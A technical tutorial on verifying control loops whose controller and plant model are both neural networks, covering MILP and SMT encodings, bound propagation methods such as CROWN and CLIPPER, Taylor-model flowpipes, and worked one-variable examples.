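# Verifying control loops whose plant model is a neural network

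## A plant model that is itself a neural network

A feedback control loop joins a controller to a physical system, called the plant, such as a pendulum, a quadrotor or a chemical reactor. The controller reads the plant's state (positions, speeds, temperatures), computes an input such as a torque or a valve setting, applies it, and a moment later reads the state again. Verifying a loop means proving that it has a desired property from every starting state in a given set. For example, the property might be that the pendulum never swings past a certain angle, or that the temperature always settles.

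Verifying a control loop requires a mathematical description of the plant, usually a set of equations from physics. If no usable equations are available, or they are too hard to analyse, engineers can train a neural network to predict the plant's behaviour and use it instead. If the controller is also a neural network, the proof has to account for two networks in a feedback loop and for the difference between the plant model and the real plant.

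In much of the work on verifying neural control, only one side of the loop is a network. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, defines a "neural feedback system" as a network controller acting on a plant whose vector field (the function that gives each state variable's rate of change) is part of the problem statement. If a second network replaces that vector field, a finished proof is about the network model of the plant rather than the original vector field.

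### The loop and the composed map

Time runs in steps. At each step the controller, a function π, turns the state x into an input u = π(x), and the plant moves to the next state

x' = f(x, u).

Here f is the plant's true behaviour, which need not have a known formula. The steps come from sampling. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the plant evolves continuously while the controller runs once every period T, which is one second in the paper's example of an aircraft collision-avoidance controller. If the input stays constant between samples, f(x, u) is the state the plant reaches one period later.

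A neural plant model f̂ takes the same x and u and returns a prediction of x'. Feeding the controller's output into it makes the input disappear:

F̂(x) = f̂(x, π(x)).

Simulating the loop means repeatedly applying F̂, the map that composes the controller π with the plant model f̂. In *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues add a function for the sensors to this map, so their closed loop is f(x, h(g(x))), where g(x) is what the controller can measure and h is the controller. When π and f̂ are both feedforward networks, F̂ is one too, and k steps of the loop form a deeper feedforward network with k copies of π and f̂. Tools for analysing single networks can therefore work on loops.

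*OVERT* (2021) uses "plant" to mean the update function itself, as is common in control theory. This usage blurs the distinction between a machine and a description of the machine, which matters a good deal when the description is a trained network.

Each layer of a feedforward network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, which means that its input space divides into regions and the output within each region is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

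### A loop small enough to solve by hand

Take a plant whose state is one number, with this controller and this neural model:

π(x) = −0.8 ReLU(x) + 0.8 ReLU(−x)

f̂(x, u) = ReLU(x + u) − ReLU(−x − u) + 0.3 ReLU(x)

For x at or above 0 the controller's second term vanishes and leaves −0.8x. For x below 0 the first term vanishes and the second equals 0.8 · (−x), which is again −0.8x. So π(x) = −0.8x everywhere. In the model, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z for every z, so the first two terms add up to x + u and f̂(x, u) = x + u + 0.3 ReLU(x). With no control, a negative state would stay where it is and a positive one would grow by 30% a step. Substituting u = −0.8x gives

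F̂(x) = 0.2x + 0.3 ReLU(x),

which is 0.5x for x at or above 0 and 0.2x below it. Starting from 1, the model loop goes through 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125; starting from −1, it goes through −0.2 and −0.04.

The reachable set is the set of all states that the loop can be in after a given number of steps, starting from a given set. From the interval [−1, 1], it is [−0.2, 0.5] after one step and [−0.04, 0.25] after two. Larger networks do not allow such exact results because, as Dutta and colleagues point out, the exact one-step set can be a union of polyhedra whose number grows exponentially with the neurons in the two networks. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the reachable set and usually some other states. For example, [−0.6, 0.6] over-approximates [−0.2, 0.5]. This interval proves that the loop is safe after one step if the unsafe states are those above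 0.7, but not if they are those above 0.55, even though the model loop never goes above 0.5 from its first step on.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) calls a method sound if the property holds whenever the method returns "holds". It calls a method complete if the method never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property fails. Methods that over-approximate are typically sound but not complete, as the unsafe set above 0.55 illustrates. Soundness is relative to the function under analysis, so when a sound tool returns "holds" for f̂, the property holds for f̂ but may still fail for the plant if f̂ models it poorly.

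A function g has Lipschitz constant L if ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y, so its output changes by at most L per unit change of input. For F̂ the smallest such constant is 0.5, so two model trajectories that start 0.1 apart are at most 0.05 apart a step later. An analyst can use a Lipschitz constant to extend what is known at one point to nearby points, and so draw conclusions about all points after checking only finitely many.

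### Forms of neural plant model

The simplest form is the next-state map already described. Engineers record transitions (x, u, x') and train the network to minimise the mean squared difference between predicted and observed next states. The network can be small. One in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and was trained on 100 trajectories. A common variant predicts the change in state instead, x' ≈ x + Δt · g(x, u), where g is the network and Δt the time step. According to *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), this gives more stable long-range predictions. Squared error favours state variables with large numerical values, according to the same paper, so training tends to fit velocities at the expense of positions. This is awkward for verification because the safety property is often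 a limit on position.

A second form keeps the known physics and learns only a correction: x' ≈ f₀(x, u) + r(x, u), where f₀ comes from textbook equations and r is a network. *Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning* (2021) gives the example of a quadrotor, where f₀ is rigid-body mechanics with forces that depend on propeller speed, and r covers what those equations leave out. This leaves the network less to learn. But f₀ usually contains sines and products, so the whole model is no longer a ReLU network, and the verification tool has to handle both the network and the nonlinear terms in f₀.

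Sensors often do not measure the full state, in which case engineers train a network to predict the next measurement from the last few measurements and inputs, y(t+1) ≈ f̂(y(t), y(t−1), …, u(t), u(t−1), …). Treating the window of past values as the state restores the standard form, because the next window drops the oldest entries and appends the newest. This raises the state dimension, since five past readings from three sensors already make fifteen numbers. Many windows are also histories that the plant could never produce, and an over-approximation will tend to include some of them.

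In a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation), the network gives the rate of change, dx/dt = g(x, u), and the next state comes from integrating g over one sampling period. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, handle both neural ODEs and next-state networks in their reachability software, DiffReach. They allow a neural ODE for complex manipulation tasks, where analytical models are unavailable, and hold the control input constant between samples. Integration adds approximation errors, which a sound tool must also enclose.

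### Measurements only, or equations too hard to use

*Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (Bemporad, 2026) distinguishes between using a network to learn a model from data and using one to simplify a function that the engineer already knows. Its pendulum example is of the second kind. Bemporad writes out the full equations for a pendulum with friction and a spring that stiffens as it twists, then replaces them with small ReLU networks of ten neurons, plus a term linear in the torque. These predict the state 0.1 seconds ahead, for angles within ±π and angular velocities within ±5 radians per second. Because he can evaluate the original equations at any state and input, he can search for the state and input where the networks' error is largest.

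An analyst who has only measurements cannot choose which states to examine. The measurements are a finite list of transitions, each starting from a state the plant happened to visit, and any claim about how the plant behaves between those states requires an assumption.

Published experiments do not always separate plant networks fitted to measurements from those that approximate known equations. Dutta and colleagues present their method as one for networks fitted to measurements, but they generated the training data for their benchmarks by simulating differential equations from the literature. The networks could therefore have been compared with the equations everywhere, although the verification step uses only the networks.

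### Why a low test error is not a bound

Engineers usually judge a learned model by its average error on data held back from training. Bemporad remarks that a small average error need not mean a small worst-case error, and the one-number loop can illustrate this. Suppose the real plant matches f̂ except when x lies in a band of width 0.002 around 0.7, where a mechanical catch raises the next state by one unit. On states drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], the average absolute error is 0.001. About 37% of test sets of 1,000 such states (0.999 to the power 1,000) would contain no point from the band and would therefore give an error of exactly zero. Yet from x = 0.7 the model predicts 0.35 and the plant goes to 1.35, an error of 1.

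That plant is contrived, but the gap between sampled and worst-case error also appears in trained networks. In *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) simulated neural networks that run partly on optical hardware with 32 imprecisely known settings. In all 120 models, a targeted search found settings with a larger error than any of 1,000 random draws. These errors were 1.08 to 3.10 times the worst of the first 200 draws. The chance of a random draw producing an error that large was at most 0.37% per model (at 95% confidence), so random testing measured how often large errors occur but underestimated the largest. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026), changing fewer than 1% of the inputs raised the error of networks that predict reactor cooling from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%.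 Neither experiment involves a control loop, and a search only shows that the worst case is at least as bad as what it found. For whole systems, *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Chen and Sankaranarayanan, reports cases in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

Feedback compounds a network's errors because each prediction becomes part of the next input. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, replaced one calculation in a simulation of a collapsing star with neural networks and counted how many steps the simulation ran before crashing. Such networks routinely explain over 99% of the variance in held-out data. Across fourteen of them, test error was almost uncorrelated with the number of steps completed, after controlling for differences between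 families of network (rank correlation −0.04). One run with a safeguard that sent unfamiliar cases back to the exact solver never crashed, but its density still drifted 19.9% too low over 6,000 steps. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar effect in balancing a pole on a cart, where a small, deliberate change to a learned model's parameters hardly changed its average fit but made the resulting control much worse.

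Testing measures a network's accuracy only over the range the test data were drawn from. In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026), a network that predicts electrical impedance had errors of 0.02–0.9% inside its training range and 19–140% outside it.

A proof about the plant needs a model error bound, which is an ε such that ‖f(x, u) − f̂(x, u)‖ ≤ ε for every pair (x, u) in a stated set, the validity domain. The bound can come from analysing known equations or from measurements combined with an assumption about the plant, but not from a test score alone.

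### Three claims that "verified" can mean

A model claim is a claim only about F̂. In the running example, the model claim is that every trajectory of F̂ that starts in [−1, 1] stays there and tends to 0. Shen and Chou say that their claims are of this kind: "Guarantees are with respect to the learned dynamics". They mention that a user could build bounds on the model's error into the reachable sets.

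A robust claim covers every system within ε of f̂ on the validity domain. Let ε be 0.1 and let the domain include all states in [−1, 1] with the inputs that the controller gives there. One step from [−1, 1] then ends in [−0.3, 0.6], so every such system that starts in [−1, 1] stays there. Convergence to 0 does not carry over from f̂ to all of these systems, because f̂ + 0.1 is one of them and can come to rest at 0.2 (0.5 · 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2). *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) makes an early attempt at a robust claim, though with a linear plant model. The paper fits the model to simulator data, refits it on 100 resampled versions of the data, and allows an error term as large as the refits' disagreement with the original. Its analysis covers every system within that margin. It is less clear whether the simulator is one of them, since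 all the refits are linear and their disagreement does not reflect what a linear model cannot express.

A device claim is about the physical machine. It follows from a robust claim only if the machine is one of the systems covered, which means that its true f stays within ε of f̂ wherever the loop goes, and that its sensors, actuators and timing behave as the mathematics assumes. No computation on f̂ alone can establish these conditions. Everett (2021) notes in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that the models engineers design with usually still differ from the systems they deploy. For example, the plant with the catch at 0.7 has an error of 1 there, ten times the ε of 0.1, so the robust claim is still true but does not apply to that plant.

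## Encoding both networks as one solver problem

A model claim concerns only the composed map F̂, so a general-purpose solver can check it. The analyst writes every operation of the loop as a constraint, adds the starting set and the unsafe states, and runs the solver to search for a trajectory from the starting set to an unsafe state. If both networks use ReLUs, the constraints describe the model loop exactly, and a search that finishes gives a definite answer. Many searches do not finish in useful time because the work can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

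### Controller and model as one deeper network

The state x enters the composed map twice, first as the input to the controller and then, together with the controller's output u, as an input to the plant model. In a strictly layered network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so extra neurons have to carry x past the controller. Two ReLUs per state variable can do this, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Other tools don't need these extra neurons. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) treats the loop as a computation graph of elementary operations, in which x can feed several nodes.

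The one-number loop has five ReLUs per step. The controller has ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the model has ReLU(x + u), ReLU(−x − u) and ReLU(x). Encoding k steps takes k copies of both networks in series, all with the same weights. Each copy needs its own variables because different values flow through it, so the total is 5k ReLUs.

Solvers can handle loops with a single network in the same way. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) computes k-step reachable sets for a ReLU controller. *OVERT* also unrolls the loop, but its plant is a set of nonlinear equations. Its solver accepts only linear and piecewise-linear relations, so *OVERT* first replaces the equations with a piecewise-linear abstraction. A ReLU plant model is already piecewise linear, so it doesn't need this step, but it only approximates the plant.

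### One ReLU as four inequalities

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give an encoding of y = max(z, 0) that needs a lower limit l and an upper limit h on the input z, with l below 0 and h above it. (They write u for the upper limit, a letter that already stands for the control input.) The encoding adds one binary variable a:

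y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ h · a

y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 selects the sloping half of the ReLU. The fourth line becomes y ≤ z, which together with the second forces y = z. The first line then requires z to be at least 0, and the third becomes y ≤ h, which already holds. Setting a = 0 selects the flat half. The third line becomes y ≤ 0, which together with the first forces y = 0. The second line then requires z to be at most 0, and the fourth becomes y ≤ z − l, which already holds because z is never below l.

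The limits must hold for every state being checked. In the one-number loop, x + u equals 0.2x, which reaches 0.2 when x runs from 0 to 1. Suppose an analyst estimated h from sampled states, none of them above 0.75, and set it to 0.15. No value of y could then satisfy the constraints for x above 0.75, so the solver would leave those states out and report a largest next state of 0.375 when the true value is 0.5. *Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applies the same encoding to neural plant models and takes the limits from recorded data. It uses the result to plan a robot's movements, where missing a state reduces performance somewhat, but in a proof it would make the method unsound.

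### The one-number loop as a program

The largest next state from the interval [0, 1] is the solution of this problem:

maximise y₃ − y₄ + 0.3y₅

subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1

y₁ = ReLU(x), y₂ = ReLU(−x)

u = −0.8y₁ + 0.8y₂

y₃ = ReLU(x + u), y₄ = ReLU(−x − u), y₅ = ReLU(x),

with each ReLU standing for its four inequalities. Since x is never negative here, y₁ and y₅ equal x and y₂ equals 0. Tjeng and colleagues call such ReLUs stable, and a stable ReLU needs no binary variable. What remains is u = −0.8x, which lies between −0.8 and 0. Interval arithmetic adds the limits of x and u as if the two were unrelated, and so puts x + u between −0.8 and 1. On those limits y₃ and y₄ could each be on either half, and each gets a binary variable, a₃ or a₄.

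With a₃ = 1 and a₄ = 0, y₃ is 0.2x and y₄ is 0. The objective is then 0.5x, which has a maximum of 0.5 at x = 1. Each of the other three settings forces x = 0, where the objective is 0. The largest next state is therefore exactly 0.5. Negative states have negative successors in this model, so 0.5 is also the maximum for starting states in [−1, 1], and the loop is safe after one step even if all states above 0.55 are unsafe. The interval [−0.6, 0.6] was too wide to prove this because it includes states above 0.55.

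A solver can usually avoid trying every setting by first letting a₃ and a₄ take any value from 0 to 1. This leaves an ordinary linear program, which is quick to solve and whose maximum is never below the true maximum. Here it is about 0.856, which is enough for a proof if the unsafe states begin at 0.9 but not if they begin at 0.55. The solver then branches by fixing a₃, which lowers the maximum to 0.5 when a₃ = 1 and to 0 when a₃ = 0. This procedure, called branch and bound, abandons a branch as soon as its relaxed maximum is no higher than a value already found elsewhere.

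How much the solver has to branch depends on the limits. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic, then solve small linear programs that include the relations between variables for the ReLUs that are still undecided. In the one-number loop, such a program contains the relation u = −0.8x and puts x + u between 0 and 0.2. Then y₃ and y₄ are stable as well, and no binary variables are left. On an image classifier, computing the limits for only the small changes under study, instead of all possible images, reduced the mean number of subproblems from about 650 to 2 and the mean time from 58 seconds to 3.5. With these techniques they verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely because most of the ReLUs were stable. Control loops probably need more branching, because a starting set usually spans quite different states and more of the ReLUs can switch.

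Work on learned plant models ran into the same difficulty. *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models* (2019) reports that the simplest encoding has a loose relaxation, which can badly slow the solver. It tightens the bounds on states and actions before the main search. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) studies how bounds pass through a controller's layers and then through linear plant equations. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives a formulation that makes the relaxation of a single ReLU neuron as tight as possible, but it needs exponentially many inequalities.

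### Satisfiability solvers and other activation functions

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers work on a yes-or-no version of the problem. The analyst writes the violation as a formula, for example "0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and F̂(x) ≥ 0.55", and the solver looks for values that make it true. Any such values are a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exist, the property holds. For k steps, the formula contains k copies of the loop and requires at least one of the resulting states to be unsafe.

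An SMT solver for ReLU networks, such as Reluplex, treats each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases (z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0) and delays that choice as long as possible. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) says that Marabou combines this kind of search with abstract interpretation, which computes over-approximate bounds with little computation.

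The choice of solver depends largely on the activation function. MILP encodings are exact for piecewise-linear functions such as the ReLU, the leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to zero) and the maximum of several inputs. Curved functions such as tanh need piecewise-linear bounds above and below the curve, which make the result an over-approximation. General SMT solvers accept a wider range of constraints, and dReal handles smooth functions like tanh directly. Li and colleagues judge that both MILP and SMT methods typically scale poorly because they make little use of parallel computing on graphics processors, and that MILP methods suit only relatively shallow networks.

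### A loop trained and verified on a plant network

In 2018 Dutta and colleagues combined these pieces for loops whose plant model is a network. They connect copies of a trained plant network and an untrained controller in a chain that covers the next several steps. They run the chain from batches of about 50 sampled starting states and score the resulting states and inputs with a cost function. For reaching a target set, the cost combines the squared size of the inputs with a smoothed measure of how near the trajectory comes to the target. For staying there, it penalises every step the trajectory spends outside the set. Backpropagation through the chain then adjusts only the controller's weights.

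This kind of training uses only sampled starting states, so the proof is a separate computation. It relies on Sherlock, a tool from *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017). Sherlock finds the range of a network's output over a given set of inputs by alternating two kinds of search. A local search follows the network's slope uphill from a sampled input until the output stops increasing. A MILP then checks whether any input gives an output at least δ higher than this value, where δ is a tolerance that the 2017 experiments set to 0.001. If one does, the local search resumes from that input. Otherwise, Sherlock reports the value plus δ, a true upper bound that exceeds the exact maximum by at most δ. On the one-number loop, a local search from x = 0.4 would climb from 0.2 to 0.5. The MILP would find no output of 0.501 or above, so Sherlock would report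 a bound of 0.501.

With several state variables, bounding each one separately gives a box, which can fit the set of possible next states poorly. Dutta and colleagues use template polyhedra instead. The analyst fixes a list of linear expressions, such as x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and Sherlock finds a lower and an upper bound for each over all possible next states, which takes two optimisations per expression at each step. The bounds on these four expressions enclose the next states in a shape with up to eight sides, which becomes the starting set for the following step.

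According to Dutta and colleagues, the computed bounds after i steps differ from the best possible ones by at most i times the tolerance δ. The best possible bounds are the exact extremes of each expression over the states that the learned loop can reach, so the result describes the accuracy of the calculation, not how well the network predicts the plant. They give no proof, and the result cannot hold for every loop. If x' = 10x, an excess of δ after the first step grows to 10δ in the second, which adds another δ. The total is 11δ, but the stated limit is 2δ. The enclosing shape can add excess even when δ is zero. If each step turns a square by 45 degrees about its centre and the template is an upright box, the box grows by a factor of about 1.41 per step, although the true set never changes size. The one-number loop at least halves every distance, so its excess stays below 2δ. In all these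 cases the computed sets contain the exact ones, so the method is sound, but they can be far larger than the stated result suggests.

One remedy is to enclose the set less often. Sherlock can treat several copies of the loop as a single network and bound the states k steps ahead in one calculation. For the turning square, eight single steps give a box 16 times too wide, while one jump of eight steps gives the original square. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) applies this method to controllers that use camera images, and finds that longer jumps generally reduce the over-approximation but make each problem harder to solve.

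To prove that the loop reaches a target set T, Dutta and colleagues remove the states already in T after each step until none are left. To prove that it stays there, they use (k, l) induction. Let X_k be the computed set after k steps. If X_k lies inside T, and l further steps bring every state of X_k back into X_k, then the loop is in T at steps k, k + l, k + 2l and so on. For the one-number loop, take T = [−0.3, 0.3] and start from [−1, 1]. The set after two steps, [−0.04, 0.25], lies in T, and the set after three, [−0.008, 0.125], lies within the set after two. The induction therefore holds with k = 2 and l = 1, so the model loop stays in T from the second step on.

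When l is greater than 1, the sets at the steps in between must also lie in T, because the loop could leave T and come back. The algorithm as printed omits this check. The induction also requires comparing X_{k+l} with X_k, but the algorithm compares it with X_l, which may be a misprint.

The experiments cover seven systems with two to four state variables. The neuron counts in the table are sums of the hidden layer sizes that Dutta and colleagues list for one step of the loop. A jump in the table is the number of steps that one calculation covers.

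| System | States | Hidden neurons per step | Jump, reachable sets | Time | Jump, staying in target | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 269 | 1 | 7.53 s | 2 | 2.8 s |
| 2 | 2 | 421 | 2 | 2 min 25 s | 2 | 1 min 3 s |
| 3 | 3 | 778 | 2 | 2 min 33 s | 5 | 3 min 10 s |
| 4 | 3 | 478 | 1 | 48 s | 3 | 17.89 s |
| 5 | 3 | 425 | 5 | 63 min 6 s | 16 | 111 min 45 s |
| 6 | 3 | 762 | 2 | 16 min 25 s | 4 | 9 min 19 s |
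| 7 | 4 | 731 | 3 | 19 min 42 s | 8 | 22 min 1 s |

System 5 took by far the longest, although its network is one of the smaller ones. It also has the longest jumps, which require 16 copies of its 425-neuron network, or 6,800 neurons in total. The systems differ in other ways too, so the table does not isolate the effect of the jump. All seven proofs of staying in the target used jumps of at least two steps, so the missing check on the steps in between is relevant to all of them.

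Dutta and colleagues did not bound the difference between the plant networks and the simulated equations that generated their training data, so all seven results are claims about the networks rather than the equations.

### How the cost grows

A loop with N_π ReLUs in the controller and N_f in the plant model needs up to k(N_π + N_f) binary variables for k steps, and each one doubles the number of possible settings. Ten steps of the one-number loop have up to 50 binary variables and about 10¹⁵ settings, although the ten-step map has only two linear pieces. Tight limits and branch and bound remove most of the settings here. However, every known MILP algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, and longer horizons tend to make the limits looser, because loose limits in early layers loosen those in all later layers.

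The number of neurons alone is a poor guide to the difficulty. In its 2017 tests, Sherlock took just under ten minutes to find the output range of a 1,500-neuron network trained on a function of two variables. It did not finish within 20 minutes on any of 100 random networks with only 250 neurons and half of the possible connections present.

Planning with neural plant models also indicates the limits of this approach. *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2021) encodes the plant network as a mixed-integer program to choose safe inputs while the system runs, but *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (2024) describes such exact methods as hardly usable in real time. *BaB-ND* (2024) tested mixed-integer programming on a simplified object-pushing task, with 36 combinations of model size and planning horizon. The solver found the optimal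 plan in 6 cases, a worse plan in 3, and no plan within 300 seconds in the other 27. Verification can run for longer, but it also requires encoding the controller network at every step. The comparison is rough because a planner must search over the inputs, while a controller fixes them.

The engineer can at least choose a plant model that suits the solver. Liu and colleagues train a ReLU network, then gradually replace its ReLUs with zero or the identity function, neither of which needs a binary variable. Two ReLUs were enough to recover each of two test functions with four linear pieces. On manipulation tasks, prediction accuracy fell only slightly as they removed ReLUs. A proof about the plant must account for any lost accuracy with a larger model error bound, so the smallest network, though easiest for the solver, may leave too little margin for safety.

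A proof that uses a Lyapunov function avoids long horizons because the solver has to check only one step of the loop, as in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026). To compute reachable sets over many steps for larger networks, verifiers usually give up exact answers and pass linear bounds through the layers. *Closing the Loop* combines such bounds with branch and bound, splitting the problem only where the bounds are too loose to decide it.

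## Computing reachable sets through both networks

According to Li and colleagues, one pass of bound propagation takes about as long as computing a gradient, so the method can handle networks on which a mixed-integer solver would not finish. However, the computed sets are over-approximations, and the unreachable states they include can make a proof fail.

### Losing the link between state and input

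For the one-number loop with x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic ignores that u depends on x, so it bounds x + u by [−0.8, 1]. After the model's other operations, the bound on the next state is [−0.8, 1.3], although the exact range is [0, 0.5].

The upper limit of 1.3 comes from pairing x = 1 with u = 0, and the lower limit of −0.8 from pairing x = 0 with u = −0.8. Neither pair can occur, because u is always −0.8x. With u fixed at 0, the same arithmetic gives [0, 1.3], so the controller appears to make the loop worse. Feeding each interval into the next step gives [−1.84, 2.33] and then [−3.70, 4.50]. The width roughly doubles at each step, even though every trajectory of the model loop at least halves its distance from 0.

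A feedback controller stabilises a plant by making the input u depend on the state, and interval arithmetic discards this dependence. A stronger controller can make the computed bounds looser, because it widens the range of u. The proof can therefore fail for a loop that is safe by a wide margin, and shrinking the starting set only delays the failure if the intervals keep growing.

### Tracing linear bounds back to the state

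CROWN, a bound-propagation method from 2018, preserves the dependence on the starting state by expressing the limits as linear functions of that state. It works backwards from the output, which for the one-number loop is the next state, y₃ − y₄ + 0.3y₅, where y₃ = ReLU(x + u), y₄ = ReLU(−x − u) and y₅ = ReLU(x). It replaces each ReLU with a straight line, substitutes the expression for that ReLU's input, and repeats this until only x remains.

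If a ReLU is stable, the replacement is exact. Otherwise its input z has a lower limit l below 0 and an upper limit h above 0, and two lines enclose its output y:

αz ≤ y ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

To find an upper bound on the output, CROWN uses the upper line for each ReLU with a positive coefficient and the lower line for each with a negative one. For a lower bound, it does the opposite. It computes each neuron's limits l and h by running the same backward pass from that neuron. The recursion ends at the starting set, whose limits are known.

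With x between 0 and 1, tracing x + u back to x gives 0.2x, which is never negative. Every ReLU is therefore stable, and the next state is 0.2x + 0.3x = 0.5x. This gives exact bounds of [0, 0.5], which prove that the loop stays out of the states above 0.55, as the interval calculation could not.

Starting from [−1, 1] is harder because x changes sign and every ReLU can switch. Setting every α to 0.5 gives [−1.05, 1.2], while the true set is [−0.2, 0.5]. Because every α from 0 to 1 gives valid bounds, α-CROWN can tighten them by adjusting the slopes with gradient descent. Well-chosen slopes give [−0.4, 0.6], which is still too wide for the proof.

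Splitting the starting set at 0 solves the problem. On [−1, 0] no ReLU switches and the linear bounds give exactly [−0.2, 0], while on [0, 1] they give [0, 0.5] as before. Branch and bound automates this splitting. Li and colleagues describe the tool α,β-CROWN, which first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries a single pass of linear bounds, and starts splitting only if both are inconclusive. It can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. One of its splitting rules multiplies the width of each state variable's range by the size of the variable's coefficient in the current linear bound, and splits the variable with the largest product.

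Splitting the starting set works best when there are few state variables, because halving each of 12 variables just once gives 4,096 pieces. The alternative is to split on a ReLU neuron, with one subproblem for nonnegative inputs to the neuron and one for nonpositive inputs. Plain linear bounds cannot use the constraint this split adds, so a further refinement, β-CROWN, includes it in the bounds with an adjustable multiplier.

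These methods also work on plant models that combine known physics with a learned correction. Li and colleagues bound the sine function with tangents and chords, and the product of two variables with planes, so that one computation can handle both the physics equations and the network.

### From one step to many

*Closing the Loop* distinguishes two ways of computing reachable sets over several steps. Concrete propagation computes a box around the states after each step and starts the next step from that box. The box records the range of each state variable, but not how the variables depend on each other or on the starting state. Symbolic propagation keeps these dependencies by tracing the linear bounds back through all the steps to the starting state.

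For the turning square from the previous section, concrete propagation gives the box that is 16 times too wide after eight turns. Linear bounds traced through all eight turns recover the original square, because each turn is linear and the bounds reproduce it exactly.

Symbolic propagation still depends on the concrete boxes. Computing the lines that enclose each ReLU requires bounds on its input at every step, and *Closing the Loop* takes the state ranges from an earlier concrete pass. If the boxes are very wide by step 20, the lines at that step are loose too. CLIPPER, the paper's algorithm, uses concrete propagation by default and switches to symbolic propagation at the steps where a box fails the safety check.

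CLIPPER can also split the set of states partway through the horizon. If it cuts the box at step 15, it recomputes the later boxes separately for each part, because the new lines are valid only for trajectories that pass through that part. With a limit of 96 pieces, allowing such cuts reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 on a model of a car and 1.7 on a rotating rigid body, compared with cutting only the starting set. The runs took 15% to 25% longer.

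In all twelve benchmark instances, drawn from a 2025 competition for verifying neural controllers, the controller is the only network. Each instance describes the plant with a formula for its rate of change, and CLIPPER uses Euler's method to step the plant forward in time. In a further experiment on emergency braking, a generative network replaces the camera, but the plant is again a simple linear formula.

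CLIPPER handled ten of the twelve instances. It proved six of the eight specifications that hold, and computed reachable sets for the four instances whose specifications fail. The next best tool, CORA, handled eight and usually gave tighter sets, because it uses shapes that fit a rotating set better than an upright box does. Two solvers based on mixed-integer programming handled only four. On the car model, they took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds, compared with 79 seconds for CLIPPER and 13 for CORA.

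These results may not fully carry over to a loop of two networks. CLIPPER splits either a state or a neuron, depending on which it estimates would tighten the bound more, and on these benchmarks it never chose a neuron. Most of the error came from the plant equations, and only 7 of the 500 neurons in the car's controller could switch during the first pass. If a ReLU network replaced the equations, the plant's curvature would be spread over many ReLUs that can switch, so splitting neurons might help much more. Computing the bounds would not be difficult, because CROWN already handles every operation in a ReLU plant model.

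### Neural ODEs and Taylor models

With a neural ODE, a sound tool must also enclose the states between samples. Shen and Chou's DiffReach does this with Taylor models. A Taylor model represents a set as a polynomial plus a remainder interval that covers the polynomial's error. The resulting sequence of enclosures, one for each short time step, is called a flowpipe.

A small example can be worked by hand. Take the network g(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x, and the equation dx/dt = g(x), starting from any x₀ between 0 and 1. The goal is to enclose x for the next 0.1 time units. A first approximation is the polynomial x₀ − x₀τ, where τ is the time elapsed. Guess that the true solution stays within 0.01 of it. Every solution satisfies

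x(τ) = x₀ + ∫₀^τ g(x(s)) ds,

so the guess can be substituted into the right-hand side. The result is the same polynomial plus x₀τ²/2, which is at most 0.005, plus the integral of the guessed remainder, which is at most 0.001 in either direction. The new remainder is [−0.001, 0.006]. This lies inside the guess of [−0.01, 0.01], which proves that the guess was valid. Repeating the substitution narrows it to about [−0.0006, 0.0051]. If the new remainder had not fitted inside the guess, DiffReach would have enlarged the guess and tried again.

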